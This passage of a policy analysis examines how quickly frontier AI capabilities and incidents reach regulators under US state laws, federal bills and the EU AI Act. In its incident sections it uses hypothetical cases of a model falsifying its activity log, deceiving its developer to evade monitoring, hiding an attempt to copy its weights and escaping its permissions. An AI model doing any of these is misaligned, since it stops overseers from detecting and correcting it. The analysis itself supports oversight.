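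A larger sample would have helped only if it contained the right situations. Anthropic's worst cases arose in long tasks, which its automated tester had trouble imitating, and the small group with access during the review could not reproduce the variety of work across the company. Wider use reveals more about a model, but it also exposes the company to whatever the model does before anyone notices the problem.

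### When the tests are too easy

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take only months to saturate tests that designers expected to remain difficult for years. A test is saturated once the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic took 35 hacking challenges from one public test, and Mythos Preview solved each of them in all ten attempts. The model also did so well on the company's automated AI-research tasks that Anthropic no longer treats them as evidence that a model is below the danger threshold.

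A developer can run saturated tests quickly, but it learns from them only that the model is above the top of the scale. To learn more, it has to build harder tests or watch the model at work, and both take longer. For a test like METR's, timing one professional on a 40-hour task takes a working week.

Anthropic has fallen back on its staff's judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check of the February Risk Report, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. For Mythos Preview, the company surveyed 18. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered those numbers, as they had for the previous model, but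 it didn't hold any. It relied most on its everyday experience with the model to conclude that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Developers need time to make this kind of judgement reliably. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. A developer that has to report in the first week may therefore pass on a false alarm, but waiting until the claims have been checked adds weeks to the delay.

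Outsiders have even less information. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to estimate 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That is more than five times METR's lower bound of 16 hours and above the top of METR's interval. METR couldn't determine whether the estimate was right because its test was saturated.

### When a finished model keeps improving

A measurement can also go out of date because the developer improves the model afterwards. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% on a test of scientific research tasks and that Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 52.6%. The standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the 28-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone still relying on the Fable 5 results would have badly underestimated the newer model.

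Such an improvement either restarts the measurement delay or lengthens it, depending on what counts as having an ability. Opus 4.6, for example, has two speed-up results, one with the standard scaffold and one with an experimental scaffold. If the ability belongs to the model and its scaffold together, it began when someone wrote the experimental scaffold, and a new delay started that day. If the ability was already in the weights, the delay began during training, and everyone who tested with the standard scaffold missed the ability. Officials worried about theft should probably prefer the second reading, because a thief who has the weights can write a better scaffold than the developer did. Under that reading, though, no measurement is final, and a developer can report only the best performance it has achieved so far.

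### Six months of automation before the public saw the figures

On 17 September Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages.

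When they were published, the August figure was between 17 and 47 days old and the February figure between 201 and 228 days old, depending on when in each month Anthropic took the measurement. It is not public when Anthropic worked out the February share, which it could have done long afterwards from old records. The company may not have known in February how little Claude was leading, or in spring how fast the share was rising.

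The share doubled about once a month from March, when it was 1%, until August. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%. But if it had held for the first 17 days of September, the share would have risen from 26% to about 37%.

Readers outside the company had other evidence in the meantime.

| Month in 2026 | What a reader could have learned about AI doing Anthropic's research |
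| --- | --- |
| February and March | A Risk Report in which the most capable model was Opus 4.6 |
| April | Staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic put the company's overall speed-up below two |
| May | Anthropic's February conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 people |
| June and July | Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted |
| August | AI made research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe it was twice as fast |
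| From 17 September | Claude led 26% of research and development in August, up from under 1% in February |

The May entry dates from 8 May, when METR (2026) published its review. The report it examined had come out more than two months earlier. The August entry comes from a new Risk Report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised on 14 August.

An attentive reader would have known by April that AI was speeding up the work, but couldn't have derived the September figure, because every disclosure used a different measure. The June figure, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code, was probably the most misleading, because writing code under close direction is much less than leading a project. If the "leads" share grew steadily from March to August, it was about 7% in June. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that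 benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over, and proposes that companies track the work itself.

Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly from now on. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also intends to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. If it does, they could see a rise like this one within weeks. A second published figure would also show whether the share is still growing at close to its summer rate.

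### What a developer can predict before training ends

There is a good argument that developers know more than this suggests. Performance improves fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, so they can train small models, measure the trend and estimate how a large one will perform. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate from very small scales, although they may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest ones. A company that expects a gain can prepare its tests early and warn officials before the training run ends. For the abilities it predicts correctly, the measurement delay could shrink to almost nothing.

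Forecasts of this kind work best for average performance across many tests. Anthropic tracks such an average with its own version of the Epoch index and describes the past trend as steady, but Mythos Preview scored above that trend. The company calculated that the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend, and attributed the gains to specific advances by its human researchers. A trend drawn through older models could not have included those advances, though the researchers behind them may have had a fair idea of what to expect.

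Particular abilities are harder to forecast, especially those that require a long chain of steps. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 70% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 3% to 60%. A developer that tracked only completed attacks would see almost none and then a jump, even if the success rate on each step had improved steadily. Anthropic's results with the Firefox browser fit this pattern. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a later, more formal version of the test.

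A developer could reduce the surprise by testing the individual steps and calculating when the whole chain is likely to work, but it has to know in advance which attack to break into steps. Hacking is understood well enough for that. The reckless behaviour that Anthropic's staff came across after 24 February was not on any list of things to test for, and a better forecast of the model's average score would not have led anyone to add it.

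## Quarterly and annual filings

A periodic filing adds a delay that depends mostly on the calendar. Suppose a developer reports every 91 days and accepts a test result on a random day between two filings. The result then waits about 45 days on average for the next filing, and 91 at most. Developers also need time to write the filing, so a rule may let them submit it some days after the period closes. With a period of P days and g days for preparation:

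*average reporting delay = P/2 + g*

*longest reporting delay = P + g*

In the water-utility example, the company took 10 days to report and the total delay was 52 days. The table shows the delays if the company had waited for a periodic filing instead, assuming 15 days to prepare the filing and the same 30 days of measurement and 12 days of handling.

| Filing period | Average reporting delay | Longest reporting delay | Average total delay |
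| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 30 days | 45 days | 72 days |
| 91 days | 60 days | 106 days | 102 days |
| 365 days | 197 days | 380 days | 239 days |

These averages hold if results arrive at random, but companies choose when to run their tests. A company that wants to delay reporting bad news can finish an assessment just after the period closes and gain three months without breaking any rule.

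A filing describes a model as it was when the company last assessed it, so the age of the assessment also matters. If a company assesses its models every 91 days and files every 91 days, on unrelated schedules, a new ability goes unassessed for 45 days on average and then unreported for another 45. The total delay can reach 182 days, not counting time for testing and preparation. Requiring companies to finish an assessment just before each filing would remove most of the delay between the two, probably at little cost. Even then, officials would have to rely on each filing for three months.

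### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The US government once planned quarterly filings for frontier developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly (Federal Register, 2024).

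The rule applied to any company that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau thought that at most 15 companies met these thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold.

Companies had to email a notification of their activities by the 15th of April, July, October and January. The bureau would then send them questions, which they had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the security of the training process, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming. Companies had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

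If a company reported only on the quarter that had just ended and used all the time it was allowed, an alarming red-team result obtained at a random point in a quarter would have taken an average of 90 days to reach the bureau, and at most 136. The average includes about 45 days until the quarter ended, 15 until the notification date and 30 for the company's answers. Both totals exclude the time the bureau took to send its questions, which the proposal did not limit. A more cooperative company could have answered sooner and included newer results.

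The proposal was much faster for training runs, because each notification had to list activities planned for the next six months. If a company planned far enough ahead, a run would first appear in a filing between three and six months before it began. Officials could have used that time to line up specialists and prepare tests. They would have known how much computing power the run would use, but not what the model would be able to do.

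The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule was meant to carry out. But the bureau's power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, a much older law, so a later administration could probably revive the filings without new powers from Congress.

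### California's summaries of internal-use risk

California has since created its own periodic filing. SB 53, published as the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires it from large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

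Under section 22757.12(d), a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

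The default interval is three months, but the developer may follow "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the schedule. If a developer chose six months, the average wait would rise from about 45 days to 91, and the longest from 91 to 182.

A bigger weakness is that developers only have to summarise assessments they have made. Section 22757.12(d) doesn't require them to assess anything by a given date. If a company makes no assessment in a quarter, it has nothing to summarise, even if its internal model has improved greatly.

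The law requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses risk from internal use, and how it reviews assessments before using a model extensively in-house. The developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow that framework. A company that promises monthly assessments must therefore make them. But each company writes its own framework, and the framework can instead let the company decide when an assessment is due.

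The assessments also concern risk, which can change much less than capability. If a model becomes twice as good at hacking and the company tightens its safeguards to match, the company could accurately report that the risk is unchanged. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't list what a summary must contain, so the company might not have to mention the model's improvement.

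The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), as introduced, would have made the risk assessment itself compulsory, requiring developers to produce and publish one at least every 90 days. The frontier AI law that Illinois passed in 2026 instead uses California's wording, "any assessment". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law has the same three-month duty, with the summaries going to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

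Illinois may have closed one of California's gaps. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that a developer there can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state agency agrees. The statute's wording is ambiguous, because the agency's agreement could apply to the schedule or only to later written updates. The firm's reading makes more sense, since the agency would otherwise have a say over the updates but not the schedule.

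### Who may read the summaries

Developers can submit the summaries through a secure portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the California Office of Emergency Services website that carries the heading of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. If the centre's staff read the summaries first, they should be well placed to judge a hacking risk, but they may need outside help with biological weapons or a model that evades control.

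SB 53 could make that help harder to get. The office must limit access to people "with a specific need to know the information", and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The California Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The concern is reasonable because a summary might describe a weakness the company hasn't fixed.

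The permission to pass reports to other parts of government, which Kwon and Casper noted, covers incident reports and reports from employees but doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The office must review developers' incident reports, but that duty doesn't mention the summaries either. A federal specialist might still count as someone who needs to know, and the office can read the summaries it receives. But no provision requires anyone to read a summary by a particular date, so the handling delay has no upper limit.

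### Annual reports and audits

The office must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor, first due on 1 January 2027. It contains anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report. The State of California's official list of due dates, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, already runs to 2038.

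If the office reviews an incident on 2 January 2027, it doesn't have to report it until 1 January 2028, 364 days later. The average wait is about six months, plus the up to 15 days the developer has to report the incident. That is far too slow for an emergency, though the report may still help legislators decide whether to change the law. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries, so it could be nearly empty for a year in which models improved rapidly but caused no reportable incident.

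California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The definitions it must review don't include the three-month interval, so no official has a specific duty to ask whether the interval is still short enough.

Illinois gives its officials more discretion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual report from the state's emergency management agency. The report can include any information the agency considers relevant to model safety, and must include any changes to the law that it recommends. The agency could describe a trend in the summaries or recommend shorter reporting intervals, but the first report isn't due until 1 January 2029.

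The act's main addition is a yearly independent audit. Large developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the documents to be read on company premises.

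The Illinois AI safety act limits the audit to the section containing the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations in general. The incident deadlines are in a different section, although the auditor would still examine the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

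The audit would be a slow way for the state to learn of a breach. The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Suppose an audit covers one year and takes 60 days. If a breach happened at a random point in that year, the state would learn of it after 182 + 60 + 30 = 272 days on average, and 455 days at most. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model involved.

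An audit could still shorten other delays. If a company has promised to assess its models every month, an auditor can check whether it did, and a company that expects this check is less likely to skip an assessment. State officials who receive only summaries can't easily tell a skipped assessment from one that was never due.

### The case for periodic filings

Periodic filings can show a trend even if no incident occurs. No incident deadline would have required Anthropic to report the share of its research that Claude led, because automating research isn't an incident. If that share grew steadily from March, a quarterly filing on 15 July, 64 days before Anthropic published its figures, could have shown it rising from 1% to about 7%. This assumes that Anthropic was already measuring the share and had to include it in the filing.

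Officials need at least three filings to see whether a growth rate is rising, because two filings give only one rate. The first and third quarterly filings are six months apart, so officials would be slow to notice an acceleration, and measurement error could delay them further.

A regular schedule can also help officials distinguish a company with nothing new to report from one that has failed to file. The Commerce proposal would have required a company that had reported once and then had nothing to add to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement for a developer that has made no assessment.

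Quarterly filing also takes less work than continuous reporting. The bureau estimated that its rule would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, which is still very little for a business that can afford to train a frontier model. The bureau explained in the Federal Register that it chose a quarterly schedule to get timely information while letting companies plan ahead and easing their burden. Continuous reporting would probably require a permanent connection to each company's test results and enough government staff to watch them.

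Shared filing dates can create a backlog for the office that reads the filings. If 15 companies file on the same day and one specialist needs two working days for each filing, the specialist finishes the last one six weeks later. Those companies would send 60 quarterly filings a year, or about one every six days if each company had its own filing date. The specialist could then finish almost every filing before the next arrived.

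## Incident deadlines and the European two-week notice

An incident deadline starts running when a developer learns that something has gone wrong, so the report doesn't have to wait for the end of a quarter. California's deadline, set by SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is much shorter, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT. Both deadlines apply to any developer above the 10^26-operation training threshold, whatever its revenue, so companies too small to have to file quarterly summaries must still report incidents.

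The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines in days.

In the U.S. House of Representatives, Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would set a seven-day limit, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a 72-hour limit. A Utah bill proposed 15 days but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

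| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | in force |
| California, imminent danger | discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | police or another suitable authority | in force |
| New York | determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | new office in the Department of Financial Services | from 1 January 2027 |
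| New York, imminent danger | discovering an incident that poses such a risk | 24 hours | police or another suitable authority | from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | voluntary, but based on a binding duty |
| Moran's bill | knowing or reasonably believing that reportable activity has occurred | 7 days, or faster for imminent or ongoing risks | Secretary of Commerce | proposed |
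| FRONTIER Act | having facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, imminent danger | discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | law enforcement | proposed |
| Utah HB 286 | a safety incident | 15 days | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | failed in 2026 |

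The European deadline depends on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Infrastructure probably gets the shortest deadline because a disruption can spread while officials wait for a report.

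### When the period starts

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident. A cautious company might count from the first convincing evidence, while one that wanted more time could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. This argument is harder to make in New York because, as DWT explains, the 72 hours can start as soon as the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. It will normally have those facts before it reaches a firm conclusion.

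Suppose a developer's monitoring software raises an alert on day 0. On day 3, engineers find that the developer's model has been writing false entries in its own activity log, and they can't think of an innocent explanation. On day 19, the investigation confirms it. The table shows the latest day the company could report, assuming the event is serious enough to require a report.

| Rule | Period starts | Latest report |
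| --- | --- | --- |
| California, if discovery means confirmation | day 19 | day 34 |
| California, if discovery means reasonable belief | day 3 | day 18 |
| New York | day 3 | day 6 |

The first and last rows are 28 days apart. The shorter time limit accounts for 12 of those days and the earlier start for 16. If California cut its limit to 72 hours but left "discovering" undefined, the company could still argue that its report wasn't due until day 22.

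The two federal bills use slightly different tests for when the reporting period starts. Under the FRONTIER Act, as in New York, it starts when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that something reportable has happened, whatever the developer concludes from them. Under Moran's bill, it starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, so a company that had the facts but hadn't yet drawn the obvious conclusion might claim that its seven days had not begun.

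Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonably likely causal link between the model and the harm is enough, so the developer doesn't need proof. But if a power company has an outage and nobody tells the developer that its model was running there, the developer's two-day reporting period doesn't start.

In New York and under the FRONTIER Act, the ordinary reporting period starts when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but the 24-hour emergency period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. If discovery means confirmation, a company in the example could owe its ordinary report on day 6 and its emergency warning only on day 20. Most companies would surely warn the police sooner, but the wording doesn't clearly require it.

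### Article 52 and the size of a training run

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission about a general-purpose model with systemic risk, even if nothing has gone wrong with it. The Act classes a model this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes a model has these once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York.

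The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Companies have to reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training starts whether a run will cross the threshold, which means the Commission can receive the notice before the model exists.

Suppose a company settles its plans 30 days before a 90-day training run that will use 4 × 10^25 operations at a constant rate. The company then knows that the run will cross the threshold, so its notice is due two weeks later, 16 days before the run begins. If the two weeks started only when the run crossed the threshold, the notice would be due around day 37 of training. The words "becomes known that it will be met" therefore make the deadline about 53 days earlier.

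This gives the Commission time to prepare, much as the Commerce Department's proposal for six months' warning of training runs would have done in the United States. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. The company doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do, and Article 52 doesn't require another notice each time the model gains an ability. The water utility's officials would have learned from an Article 52 notice that a large model was coming, but not that it would be able to break into control systems.

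Training compute also becomes a worse guide to capability over time. Chan and colleagues used an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, a developer could match a given model with a tenth of the computing power after about 15 months, so a model as capable as one that crosses the threshold today could then stay well below it. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model itself, including after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Frontier models use far more than 10^25 operations, so this weakness affects smaller models first.

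It is less clear whether a developer must give notice of a model that never leaves the company. The Act mostly covers models on the European market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, suggests that the Act may not cover a model used only for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that planned to keep a model for its own research might conclude that it didn't have to give notice.

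### A theft, a deception and a capability gain

California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

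The FRONTIER Act has almost the same list, but its entries on weights and loss of control don't require death or injury. Moran's bill has a longer list of reportable activity that includes some capabilities. The table applies all the definitions to three invented events at a frontier developer.

| Rule | A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt yet | A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work | A model suddenly becomes able to break into water utilities, and nobody has used the ability |
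| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | no report | 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | no report |
| New York, from 2027 | no report | 72 hours, on the same condition | no report |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | no report unless it leads to a listed harm | no report |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 72 hours, on the same condition | no report |
| Moran's bill | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

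The EU Code specifically lists the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California and New York, a developer whose weights are stolen has nothing to report until the theft leads to an injury, which the developer may never learn of. The 24-hour rules apply only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so neither state's incident rule would require a warning even if the developer learned that the thief planned an attack for the next morning. Other laws might require one, and the developer would have good reason to call the police anyway.

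Deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident in the two state laws that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. Whether the developer must report it depends on how the developer judges catastrophic risk, a term both states reserve for mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A model that falsifies its log to hide a failed software test probably doesn't qualify, but one that falsifies it to hide an attempt to copy its own weights might. Two companies with the same evidence could reach different answers in the second case.

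The FRONTIER Act might avoid that question in some cases. It requires developers to report a loss of control even if it causes no harm, but it doesn't define "loss of control." If the term covers a model that escapes its permissions, the developer has to report the escape even if the risk of catastrophe has barely changed.

Moran's definition is even broader. It covers behaviour that suggests a model is trying to deceive its operators, get around safeguards or obtain access it shouldn't have, and it doesn't require any increase in risk. It excludes behaviour only if a test was designed to provoke it, the model isn't in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. Ordinary use could produce many reports. If a model gave ten million responses a day and tried to bypass a restriction in 0.001% of them, its developer would have 100 events a day to consider.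 The Commerce Department would need to let developers group similar events, or its staff would spend their time on trivial ones.

No incident deadline in force would require the developer to report the capability gain. The gain isn't a critical safety incident in either state, and it hasn't caused any of the harms in the European rules. The Article 52 notice depends on scale and would normally have come earlier. Signatories to the EU Code are expected to update their safety reports when a model's capabilities change materially, but the incident deadlines don't apply to those updates. The developer could mention the gain in California's quarterly summary if it had assessed the resulting risk from internal use.

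Only Moran's bill would make the capability gain reportable in itself. It covers capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important infrastructure, or the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, on a scale that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. In the original water-utility example, tests first suggested the ability on day 21 and the team accepted the finding on day 30. A seven-day deadline starting on one of those dates would make the report due on day 28 or day 37, instead of day 40 when it was actually sent. After the same 12 days of handling, the official would hear on day 40 or day 49 instead of day 52.

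The bill also covers evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research "when unprompted". That condition could exclude most real cases, since researchers normally give a model a task before it does anything. The bill would require reports of sharp gains in other areas, such as persuasion, only if the Commerce Department added them by regulation.

The duty may also fail to cover some unreleased models, because it applies only to models that the Secretary of Commerce has designated under rules due within 180 days of enactment. If designation works by threshold, a new checkpoint could qualify automatically. But if the Secretary has to name each model, a developer wouldn't have to report on an unreleased one until the government knew enough about it to designate it.

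### What happens after Commerce receives a report

Moran's bill would also limit part of the handling delay by giving Commerce 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report describing an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Even if the developer used its full seven days, Congress would know within nine days of the developer's reasonable belief.

The bill gives Commerce 30 days to send Congress reports on less urgent cases, but that limit refers to "paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill covers supplemental reports. Under a literal reading, Commerce would never have to send Congress an ordinary first report, though the drafters probably meant to include it.

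Members of Congress can ask questions and hold hearings, but they can't order water utilities to make repairs. The bill lets Commerce share reports with agencies that might be able to act, but sets no deadline for doing so. The FRONTIER Act requires its new Under Secretary to review every developer's report, also without a deadline. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the same official would register developers, write the rules and license the organisations that verify companies' safety work. With these other duties, the official could easily take more than 72 hours to review a report filed under a 72-hour deadline.

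### Where the federal proposals stand

Neither bill was law at the beginning of December 2026. The copy of Moran's bill on his House website is an introductory text dated 23 June, with the bill number blank. Moran has since become a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September, and to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By November, Trahan was rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe a version that would expand safety incident reporting, but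 Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Lau and colleagues do not specify whether the expanded reporting would include near misses or incidents that a developer should have known about. Each addition would change the deadlines differently.

Adding near misses would change which events trigger a report. Moran's bill already includes some, but only if luck, a third party or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. If a user nearly gets a model's help with a weapon and then gives up, the event may be reportable as a near miss, but it isn't if the developer's filter blocks the last answer. This keeps routine safeguard successes out of the reports, but it also leaves out cases where a safeguard barely worked. GovAI's *Improving Frontier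 AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It notes that California officials decided the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold.

A "should have known" rule would start the reporting period before the developer knew of the incident. Suppose a company reviews its logs every four weeks and finds on day 28 that its model broke into a network on day 0. If the company has 72 hours from when it reasonably believes an incident occurred, its report is due on day 31. If a competent company would have noticed by day 2, a "should have known" rule makes the report due on day 5, 23 days before the company learns of the incident. The threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to review their logs more often. It could also tempt a company that finds an old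 incident to keep quiet, since reporting it would reveal the missed deadline.

The rewrite would also affect state deadlines. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. The version Trahan outlined on 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by 29 November, so it's unclear how that test would apply to a state law with a longer deadline but a broader definition of an incident.

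California and New York can also let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's own, or stricter. DWT notes that New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California's law allows the state to accept a federal rule under which it receives no reports, so action by Congress could leave its officials knowing less than before.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators could alert officials even if the developer disagreed about the danger.

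The White House has asked for even faster reports. In October, its Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force then asked a senior defence official to design the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's controls. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The invented deception would probably qualify, but the theft wouldn't, because a person carried it out, and the capability gain wouldn't unless the model acted on it.

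### Fast reports and accurate ones

A developer that reports within 72 hours will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic's staff at first overestimated Mythos Preview's research contributions, and security alerts can be just as misleading. Officials who act on a mistaken report may order unnecessary repairs or accuse the wrong attacker. If reports are often wrong, officials may also take the next one less seriously.

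Reading mistaken reports would probably take a modest amount of time if the definition is narrow. If developers sent 60 early reports a year, half of them mistaken, and a specialist spent two working days on each, the mistaken ones would take 60 working days, or about a quarter of one person's year. In the log example, the early start and short limit brought the report forward by up to 28 days. A broad definition such as Moran's could produce hundreds of reports a week, and the time spent reading them could then outweigh the benefit of getting reports earlier.

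A fast deadline is also easier to meet if the first report can be short. SB 53's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A company that has established a reasonable belief should already have most of this. Finding the cause takes longer, but officials can often decide whether to warn utilities without knowing it.

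Amended reports let a company send the basic facts quickly and correct them later. California and New York permit them but don't require them, so a company could send a vague report at the deadline and never add to it. Moran's bill would require supplemental reports as important new information became available. The EU Code also sets dates. Signatories update their reports on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They can leave the root cause analysis out of the first report. Of these approaches, the European one gives officials the best chance of getting both an early warning and a full explanation, though companies that haven't signed the Code don't have to follow its schedule.

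Companies may still write cautiously if they fear being fined for an honest mistake. New York can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and DWT lists inaccurate information among the grounds for a fine. A developer with three days to report therefore has a reason to leave out anything it can't yet prove. The state could reduce that pressure by clarifying that a suspicion labelled as such isn't a false statement, even if it proves wrong.

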